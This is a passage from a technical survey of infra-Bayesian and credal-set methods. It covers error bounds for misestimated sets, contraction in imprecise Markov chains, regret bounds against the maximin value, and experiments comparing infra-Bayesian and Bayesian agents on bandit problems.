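The proof groups histories by their first T steps. Suppose two policies agree up to time T. An environment's response depends only on what has already happened, so each group has the same probability under both policies. Histories in the same group are at most g^T apart, so the KR distance between the two distributions over histories is also at most g^T. This holds for every environment in the set, and taking the closed convex hull doesn't increase the distance, so the two credal sets are at most g^T apart.

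With g = 0.99, an agent that follows an optimal policy for 460 steps and then acts arbitrarily loses less than 0.01 in guaranteed utility. The argument holds even if nature's choices are dependent across steps, but only if the environment cannot predict the agent's policy. If it could, it might behave differently at the first step depending on what the agent plans to do at step 1,000.

Gelb also uses this result to show that an optimal policy exists. The deterministic policies form a compact space, and the guarantee is a continuous function of the policy if the utility is continuous.

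### When errors stop growing

For a fixed one-step error e, the bound g·e/(1 − g + g·e) goes to 1 as the discount factor g goes to 1. A very patient agent can still have a good guarantee if the influence of the past on the process gradually fades.

Suppose the conservation group acts only when tigers are extinct, and each year its attempt to reintroduce them succeeds with probability 0.3. If the probability that there are tigers this year ranges from x to y, next year it ranges from 0.3 + 0.5x to 0.3 + 0.62y. The difference between any two starting ranges shrinks each year to at most 0.62 of its size, so every starting range converges to the range from 0.6 to about 0.789.

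Now suppose the agent puts the lowest survival probability at 0.79 instead of 0.8, so e = 0.01. Each year, at most 0.62 of the old error remains and at most 0.01 is added. The total therefore stays below

0.01 · (1 + 0.62 + 0.62² + …) = 0.01 / 0.38 ≈ 0.026.

The actual long-run error is about 0.012, because the lower end converges to 0.588 instead of 0.6. In general, if every step shrinks distances by a factor c below 1, the total error from the steps stays below e/(1 − c), however long the process runs.

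Škulj proves bounds of this kind for imprecise Markov chains with finitely many states, using total variation. The contraction factor is the largest Hausdorff distance between the one-step credal sets of any two states, which is 0.62 for the tigers. If a single step doesn't contract but r steps together contract by a factor ρ < 1, the long-run error is at most r·e/(1 − ρ). Škulj assumes that both chains are uniquely convergent, meaning their long-run credal sets don't depend on where they start. A chain is uniquely convergent exactly when some number of steps contracts.

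In Škulj's numerical example, two three-state chains have a one-step distance of 0.05, and one of them has a contraction factor of 0.60 per step. These values bound the long-run distance by 0.125. The distance computed from the probability ranges of the individual states is 0.047, though the full credal sets may be somewhat further apart.

An agent can force any such chain to contract by mixing each credal set with the set of all distributions. If the set of all distributions gets weight w, the contraction factor is multiplied by 1 − w. But the mixing adds an error of up to w per step. If the original chain didn't contract at all, the bound on the total error is w/w = 1, which is the largest possible distance, so the mixing doesn't help.

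Contraction improves the discounted bound too. If the current state soon stops mattering, V differs little between states, and it costs little to misjudge the next one. The largest difference in V between two states is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g·c), which lowers the error bound to

g·e / (1 − g·c).

For the reintroduced tigers with g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this bound is about 0.026, compared with 0.50 without contraction. The factor c depends on the policy, so an agent that compares several policies needs contraction under each one.

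The effect of the starting state can also fade because the process always ends in the same disaster. Without reintroduction, the policy of doing nothing contracts by a factor of 0.92, since the tigers eventually die out under every allowed distribution. If extinction and a perfectly safe population are both permanent, there is no contraction, because the effect of the starting state never fades.

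### Long-run credal sets in larger state spaces

Appel and Kosoy prove a fixed-point theorem for *infra-Markov chains* that also covers infinitely many states, such as the natural numbers. They assume that states are at most 1 apart and that each state x has a credal set K(x) of distributions over the next state. They also require a single c < 1 such that, for all states x and y,

H(K(x), K(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y),

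where H is built on KR distance. There is then exactly one credal set that the chain leaves unchanged, and the chain converges to it from every starting credal set.

When there are finitely many states, all at distance 1 from each other, the condition is fairly weak. It requires that, for any distribution allowed in one state, every other state allows a distribution with at least one possible next state in common. A chain that alternates between two states fails the condition, because two copies that start in different states are never in the same state at the same time.

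The same condition gives an error bound. Let S and S' be the credal sets that the true and estimated chains, respectively, leave unchanged, and let the chains' one-step sets be at most e apart in every state. Applying one step of the true chain to both S and S' brings them to within c · H(S, S') of each other. Applying the estimated chain to S' instead adds at most e to this distance. Since each chain leaves its own set unchanged, H(S, S') ≤ c · H(S, S') + e, so the distance is again at most e/(1 − c). This argument requires only one of the two chains to contract.

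Caprio and colleagues prove a continuous-time version in the current revision of their fixed-point paper, first posted in 2025. They assume a compact metric state space, a family of Markov models between which nature can switch, and a technical measurability condition. For some λ > 0, every model must shrink KR distances at least as fast as e^(−λt). Under these assumptions, exactly one credal set stays unchanged over time, and every other credal set converges to it at this rate. If the one-step sets of two such families differ by at most k·s over every short time s, their long-run sets are at most k/λ apart, where λ can be the larger of the two families' rates.

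Contraction doesn't remove the uncertainty itself. In one example with two states, one model has a long-run probability of 1/4 for the second state and the other has 3/4. Both models contract at rate 4, but because either one can apply indefinitely, the long-run credal set contains every probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Even if the agent estimates this range accurately, its guarantee for a bet on the second state can be only 1/4.

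### When steps push states apart

The discounted bound also works with KR distance if the reward has a Lipschitz constant L and the one-step sets satisfy the condition on K(x) and K(y) above, possibly with c greater than 1. The guarantee V then has a Lipschitz constant of at most (1 − g)L/(1 − g·c), and the total error is at most

g·L·e / (1 − g·c),

provided that g·c is below 1. Discounting can therefore make up for steps that push states slightly apart. With g = 0.99 and c = 1.005, the bound is about twice as large as with c = 1.

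If g·c is above 1, a tiny error in KR distance can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a vehicle's deviation from its course doubles at every step until it reaches 1, and the reward is 1 minus the deviation. With g = 0.99, a vehicle that starts exactly on course has a value of 1, but one that starts 0.001 off course has a value of only about 0.09, because its deviation reaches 1 after ten steps.

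Such a value function can remain non-Lipschitz under worst-case reasoning. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example in which the robust and ordinary calculations coincide and the value function isn't Lipschitz. An agent in such an environment can't rely on a small KR distance between one-step sets, so it needs closeness in total variation or a direct bound on the distance between whole histories.

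## Can the set be learned closely enough from data?

The error bounds so far take the distance between the true and the estimated credal set as given. An agent that learns from experience often can't make this distance small, however much data it collects.

Suppose A's true range of success probabilities is 0.6 to 0.8, but nature picks 0.7 every time. The agent would see the same data if the true set contained only 0.7, so it can't tell which set is the true one. The two sets are 0.1 apart in Hausdorff distance, so any estimate is at least 0.05 away from one of them. No estimation method can therefore keep the error below 0.05 in both cases, even after a million tries.

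Data can still rule sets out. If nature varies its choice, the average of its choices stays in the set because the set is convex, and the long-run frequency of success approaches this average. A long-run frequency of 0.55 therefore rules out the range 0.6 to 0.8. But no frequency rules out the range 0 to 1, so the agent can discover that a set is too small but not that it is too large.

### Data from several members of the set

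An agent can learn more if it sees data from several members of the set and knows which data belong together. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) study a learner that receives several training sets, each from a different distribution, such as patient records from several hospitals. The learner turns these into a credal set, for instance by estimating one distribution from each training set, allowing for some contamination, and taking the convex hull.

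Even without the allowance for contamination, such a hull can come close to the true set. Suppose every corner of the true set is within r of the distribution behind some training set, and the learner estimates each of these distributions to within e. The hull of the estimates is then within r + e of the true set in Hausdorff distance. Larger training sets reduce e, but reducing r requires training sets from more varied distributions. If the true range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the training sets come from 0.65 and 0.75, r is 0.05 however large the training sets are.

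Another construction in the same paper caps the probability of each outcome. In an example with three outcomes and four training sets, the highest estimated probabilities of the outcomes are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing these by the largest, 0.8, gives caps of 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The resulting set contains all four estimated distributions, but it also lets any single outcome have probability 0. A bet on one outcome therefore has a guarantee of 0, although the estimated probabilities of that outcome may be much higher.

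Caprio and colleagues assume that the next data set comes from a member of the credal set, and they leave it to future work to guarantee this. Their bounds also loosen as the set's diameter in total variation grows. Suppose a learner picks the best of 100 classifiers on 1,000 examples from one member, and one of the classifiers makes no errors under that member. With 95% probability, the chosen classifier's error rate under that member is at most 0.0076. For any other member, the bound increases by the set's diameter. If the diameter is 0.2, the bound is about 0.208, and more examples from the first member can't bring it below 0.2.

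Much of the work on robust reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming, as Appel and Kosoy note, that the credal sets are balls and the training data come from their centres. For example, an agent may train in a simulator before acting in the real world. If the agent knows the radius, it only has to learn the centre. An agent that learns in the real world can't rely on this assumption, because its data come only from the distributions that nature picks.

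### Regret against the maximin value

For this harder case, Appel and Kosoy study how much reward the agent collects while it learns, instead of trying to identify the set. The agent starts with a class of what they call multivalued models. Each model M assigns a credal set M(a) to every action a. A model is true if nature always stays within its sets, so several models can be true at once. If nature always picks 0.7, both "exactly 0.7" and "0.6 to 0.8" are true.

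Let v_M(a) be the guarantee of action a under M, and let V_M be the maximin value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent's *regret* against M over T rounds is

T · V_M − (expected total reward),

in the worst environment that stays within M's sets.

Suppose B pays 0.65 for certain. B is the better choice under the model "0.6 to 0.8", and A is better under "exactly 0.7". An agent with low regret against both must earn an average close to 0.7 if nature always picks 0.7, and close to 0.65 if nature always picks 0.6. It can do this without learning which set limits nature's choices, by trying A and returning to B if A pays less on average.

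Researchers who study learning against an adversary usually compare the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy use the maximin value instead because, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best fixed action grows exponentially with episode length, whatever the agent does.

### Accuracy and optimism

In each round, the agent has an estimated model M'. Appel and Kosoy measure the error of M' at action a by the directed Hellinger distance from the estimate to the true model, D(M'(a) → M(a)). This distance is zero if M'(a) lies inside M(a), because nature could then produce any distribution in the estimate.

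The estimate can be a single distribution for each action, as it is in their algorithm. The distance in the other direction would then be useless as a target. Any single success probability is at least 0.1 in total variation from some member of the range 0.6 to 0.8, so that distance could never fall below 0.1.

By the one-sided bound for guarantees, the agent then understates its guarantee by at most √2 · D(M'(a) → M(a)), where the √2 converts Hellinger distance to total variation. But the agent can still greatly overstate its guarantee.

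Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm that, according to a true model, pays at least 0.7 on average. The environment always pays 0.8, and the estimate is always 0.9. Since 0.9 is also at least 0.7, the directed distance is zero in every round, yet the agent expects 0.1 too much. If another arm always paid 0.85, the agent would keep choosing the first arm and lose 0.05 per round. This can't happen with an ordinary model that assigns one distribution to each arm, because an accurate estimate then has to be close to what the environment pays.

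They therefore bound two totals separately, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The *inaccuracy bound* β limits the sum over all rounds of the expected squared distance D²(M'(a) → M(a)).
- The *optimism bound* α limits the sum over all rounds of the expected reward under the estimate minus the expected reward in the actual environment.

Simply averaging past rewards doesn't keep optimism low. Suppose the arm that pays at least 0.7 pays 0.9 for 500 rounds and then 0.7 for another 500. In the second half, the running average is too high by a total of about 69, which is about 0.07 per round over all 1,000 rounds. If both halves are a thousand times longer, the total is also about a thousand times larger, so the average error per round stays about the same.

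### From estimates to decisions

The agent still has to turn its estimate into an action. Appel and Kosoy adapt the *Estimations to Decisions* algorithm, which earlier researchers designed for ordinary models. It draws the action from a distribution p that balances reward against information. Playing p may earn less than V_M for some model M, but only if the actions are likely to reveal a difference between M and the estimate.

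A number called the *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* measures how well p can do this. Give each model M a weight w(M), with a total weight of at most 1. The coefficient dec(ε) is the largest possible value of

Σ w(M) · E[V_M − v_M'(a)], subject to Σ w(M) · E[D²(M'(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²,

when nature picks the weights, the agent picks p to keep the result low, and the estimate M' is the worst one possible. The expectations are over actions drawn from p. The coefficient is "fuzzy" because a model at a squared distance of 2ε² still counts, with half the weight. A sharp cutoff had left Appel and Kosoy with no bound on the regret against models just beyond it.

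Their Theorem 1 sets ε = √(β/T) and bounds the regret against every model in the class:

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

The proof splits each round's regret into two parts. The first is the amount by which the estimate's expected reward exceeds the actual expected reward, and these amounts add up to at most α. The second is the shortfall V_M − v_M'(a). If the expected squared distance from the estimate to M is at most ε², the expected shortfall is at most dec(ε). If the squared distance is k times ε², M gets a weight of 1/k, so the shortfall can be up to k · dec(ε). The squared distances add up to at most β = Tε², so the shortfalls add up to at most 2T · dec(ε). The last term covers the chance that one of the two bounds fails.

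How fast dec(ε) shrinks therefore determines whether the agent can learn. If it shrinks in proportion to ε, and β and α stay small enough, regret grows roughly like √T. If it shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows like T^(3/4), while Appel and Kosoy's lower bound grows roughly like √T, so the exact rate is unknown. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

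### A prediction market as an estimator

Theorem 1 requires an estimator with small β and α. Appel and Kosoy build one for finitely many models and outcomes by simulating a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, and an additional bettor, the pessimist, bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. Another bettor with a tiny stake prevents division by zero. In each round, the market sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome.

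Let m be the forecast for the chosen action and μ the member of M(a) nearest to it. After outcome o, the wealth of M's bettor is multiplied by

√(μ(o) / m(o)) + D²(m → M(a)).

If the forecast lies in M(a), μ equals m and the bettor's wealth doesn't change. If M is true and the forecast lies outside M(a), the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows on average by at least the squared distance. This holds whichever distribution in M(a) the outcome is drawn from, because M(a) is convex. For a class of n models, the bettor starts with 1/(2n) of the total wealth and can never hold more than the total, so the squared distances can't add up to much more than ln(2n).

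The pessimist prevents optimism in the same way. The market multiplies the pessimist's wealth by 1 + η · (forecast reward − actual reward), where η is √(ln 2 / T) and T is at least 3. If T is 1,000 in the example with a reward of 0.8 and a forecast of 0.9, the pessimist's wealth doubles in about 264 rounds. The pessimist starts with almost half of the total wealth, so the market can't keep forecasting 0.9 for much longer than that.

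Theorem 2 gives the resulting bounds:

β ≤ ln(2n/δ) and α ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

For 1,000 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, β is about 12.2 and α is about 470, so the average squared distance per round is at most 0.0012 and the average optimism is at most 0.047. The bound on inaccuracy doesn't grow with T and is close to the bound for Bayesian updating with ordinary models.

If dec(ε) equaled ε, these numbers would limit the regret to about 0.14 per round. With a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the limit would fall to about 0.015.

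### Enlarged models for infinite classes

An infinite class has too many models for each to have its own bettor. Appel and Kosoy cover the class with finitely many models, so that every model M has some N in the cover that is within ε of it for every action. They measure this with the symmetric Hausdorff distance built on Hellinger distance. The smallest number of models in such a cover is the *covering number* of the class.

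N may be false even if M is true, so the market uses enlarged models, which add to each set N(a) every distribution within ε of it. The enlarged version of N contains M and is therefore true whenever M is.

Both directions of the distance matter here. The one from M to N ensures that the enlarged model contains M. The one from N to M ensures that the enlarged model isn't much larger than M. Without this second condition, the range from 0 to 1 could stand in for every range of success probabilities, and the agent would learn nothing. With both conditions, every member of the enlarged model is within 2ε of M, and

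β ≤ 2 ln(2C(ε)/δ) + 8Tε²,

where C(ε) is the covering number. The agent can choose ε to make this bound as small as possible. If the class has a finite number of parameters, C(ε) typically grows like a power of 1/ε. Setting ε to 1/√T then gives a bound that grows only with the logarithm of T. The optimism bound stays the same. The number of outcomes still has to be finite, which avoids the difficulty of learning continuous distributions in total variation.

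An agent can also use enlarged models if its whole class is slightly wrong. Suppose no model in the class is true, but nature always stays within ε of the sets of some model N. The enlarged version of N is then true, and its maximin value is at most √2 · ε below N's maximin value, V_N. With ε = 0.01, an agent with low regret against the enlarged model averages at most about 0.014 less than V_N in the long run.

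### How sharply a set moves with its parameters

In some classes, an algorithm can learn the relevant features of the set whatever nature does. Kosoy gives the example of an algorithm that sets the traffic lights in a small city. The expected number of trips on one road is an unknown constant, and so is the expected combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. Drivers may split the combined trips between the two destinations in any way, perhaps in response to the lights. Every distribution in the credal set has the same two expected values, so the algorithm can learn both from average traffic however drivers split their trips. It still can't predict the split, so it plans for the worst one.

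This is a *linear imprecise bandit*. A hypothesis consists of Z unknown parameters. These give W linear equations for each arm, and the arm's credal set contains all outcome distributions that satisfy them. Errors in the parameters cause errors in the equations, and two quantities describe how much those errors can change the credal sets.

The first is an angle. Equations can have solutions with negative entries, which aren't probability distributions. For each such solution, Kosoy divides its distance from the nearest probability distribution by its distance from the nearest member of the credal set. The *sine* S is the smallest such ratio over all solutions, arms and hypotheses. If S is small, a solution can be almost a probability distribution and still be far from every member of the credal set.

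For example, let the outcomes be a, b and c, and let the true equation be p(c) = 0.01 · (p(a) − 0.5). Since p(c) can't be negative, p(a) is at least 0.5, so the guarantee of a bet on a is 0.5. If the agent mistakenly adds 0.001 to the right-hand side, p(a) can be as low as 0.4. The error in the guarantee is a hundred times the error in the equation, because the line of solutions is almost parallel to the edge of the triangle where p(c) = 0. Here S is about 0.0099.

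The sine also gives a general bound. Suppose a member of the estimated set is within e of some solution of the true equations. That solution is then within e of a probability distribution, so it is within e/S of a member of the true set. The estimated member is therefore at most

e · (1 + 1/S)

from the true set. In the example, e is 0.001 and the bound is 0.102, while the actual distance is 0.1. The factor 1 + 1/S appears in the regret bounds too.

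Many natural constraints have a large sine, S. Fixing one conditional probability gives S = 1, and fixing the probabilities of m logically independent events gives S ≥ 1/m. With finitely many outcomes, S is also at least q if some member of each credal set gives every outcome probability at least q.

The second quantity, R, measures the size of the parameters on a scale set by their effect on the equations. If each arm has one equation and its coefficients determine all the parameters, the agent can rescale the problem so that R is at most the largest of the arms' *condition numbers*. An arm's condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest effect that a parameter change of a given size can have on its equation. When this ratio is large, observations from one arm can leave an error in the parameters that barely affects that arm but greatly changes another arm's credal set.

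In one of Kosoy's examples, most arms have nearly the same credal set whatever the parameters are. For each arm, the set swings round completely within a tiny range of parameter values, about 1/R wide. This makes the right arm hard to find. If R grows like N^(3/2), where N is the number of rounds, every agent's expected regret is proportional to N.

A small S can also make learning slow. In another example, the outcomes lie in a space whose dimension grows with a number D. When S is about 1/N, regret is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)), with an exponent that approaches 1 as D grows. As S goes to zero, the equations in this example turn into inequalities. Kosoy reports that hypotheses that only bound an arm's expected reward from below or above often have poor regret bounds for similar reasons.

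### Optimistic hypotheses and overlapping sets

Kosoy's algorithm, *IUCB*, keeps every hypothesis compatible with the data so far. It picks the one with the highest maximin value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome has narrowed down the parameters.

This works even if the credal sets of the chosen hypothesis and the true one overlap. While nature stays in the overlap, the data can't refute the chosen hypothesis, but the arm also yields at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees. The algorithm picked the hypothesis for its high maximin value, so this guarantee is at least the true maximin value, and the agent has no regret. If nature leaves the overlap to lower the reward, the average outcome refutes the chosen hypothesis.

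For learning, the important distance between two sets is therefore the smallest distance between their members, not the Hausdorff distance. Kosoy uses this distance to define a *gap* g. Whenever an optimistic hypothesis recommends an arm that isn't actually optimal, its credal set for that arm is at least g from the true one. If g is positive, regret grows only logarithmically in N.

Without a gap, and with finitely many outcomes, IUCB's regret is at most of order

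(1 + 1/S) · R · Z² · √(W·N),

up to logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z with their market and decision rule, so for ten parameters the bound is ten times smaller. This is also how regret depends on the number of parameters in ordinary linear bandits. Neither work gives an efficient way to compute its algorithm's choices.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Appel and Kosoy also apply their method to robust Markov decision processes with n states, k actions and episodes of H steps. They treat each episode as one round and the agent's policy for that episode as its action. The class contains every assignment of credal sets to states and actions, subject to a limit on rewards. It has infinitely many dimensions, so they can't cover it as before.

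They learn much less than the full sets by replacing each model with a surrogate that recommends one action for each state and step. The surrogate requires only that this action's reward plus a certain function of the next state have an expected value of at least some constant. It doesn't constrain the outcomes of other actions. The surrogate is true whenever the original model is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original. For the tigers, a surrogate that recommends managing the population would include no information about the risk of doing nothing.

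The surrogates consist of inequalities, which caused trouble in Kosoy's example. But that example has infinitely many arms, whereas the bound here may grow with the number of states and actions. After T episodes, regret is at most of order

H · √(n³·k·T),

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, from research on unknown Markov games, is of order H² · (n·k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). One of its factors of H comes from a looser limit on rewards.

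The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. Without the extra factor of H, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when T exceeds n⁷·k. For ten states and five actions, that means more than 50 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can also achieve regret that grows like √T.

### A working infra-Bayesian agent

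Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on two-armed bandits and on problems in which a predictor anticipates the agent's policy. Without Knightian uncertainty, it made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent. In Newcomb's problem, it chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn them from data.

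In another test, the first arm's success probability can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 in each round, and the second arm's anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second arm, which guarantees it a success probability of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent may pick either arm, depending on its prior, although a uniform prior also leads it to the second. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, even if the first arm consistently succeeds more often. An agent with low regret against a class that also contained smaller sets would have to exploit that pattern.

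In the main experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms succeeds with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that runs last 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but treats whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

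| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, a stricter standard than the maximin value. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent avoids the better arm in 99 of 100 rounds, so its median regret is almost the highest possible. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret bounds remain linear in the number of rounds.

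None of these experiments tests a misestimated set. Aryal and colleagues give the agent its set, which always contains the true environment. Only the Bayesian agents ever start with a wrong belief.

A small error in the set could be disastrous in the risky worlds. If the set left out those worlds, the agent would act like a Bayesian agent that is certain it is in a safe world. The safe and risky versions of the trapped arm are only 0.01 apart in total variation, but their expected rewards are 0.7 and −9.3. This difference of about 10 is consistent with the total variation bound, because rewards range over 1,001 units and 1,001 × 0.01 is also about 10.

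Such an agent would also need a very long time to benefit from the market's bounds, which apply to rewards between 0 and 1. On that scale, the difference of 0.4 between the two arms in a safe world shrinks to 0.0004. With δ = 0.01, the bound on average optimism takes more than a hundred million rounds to fall below 0.0004.
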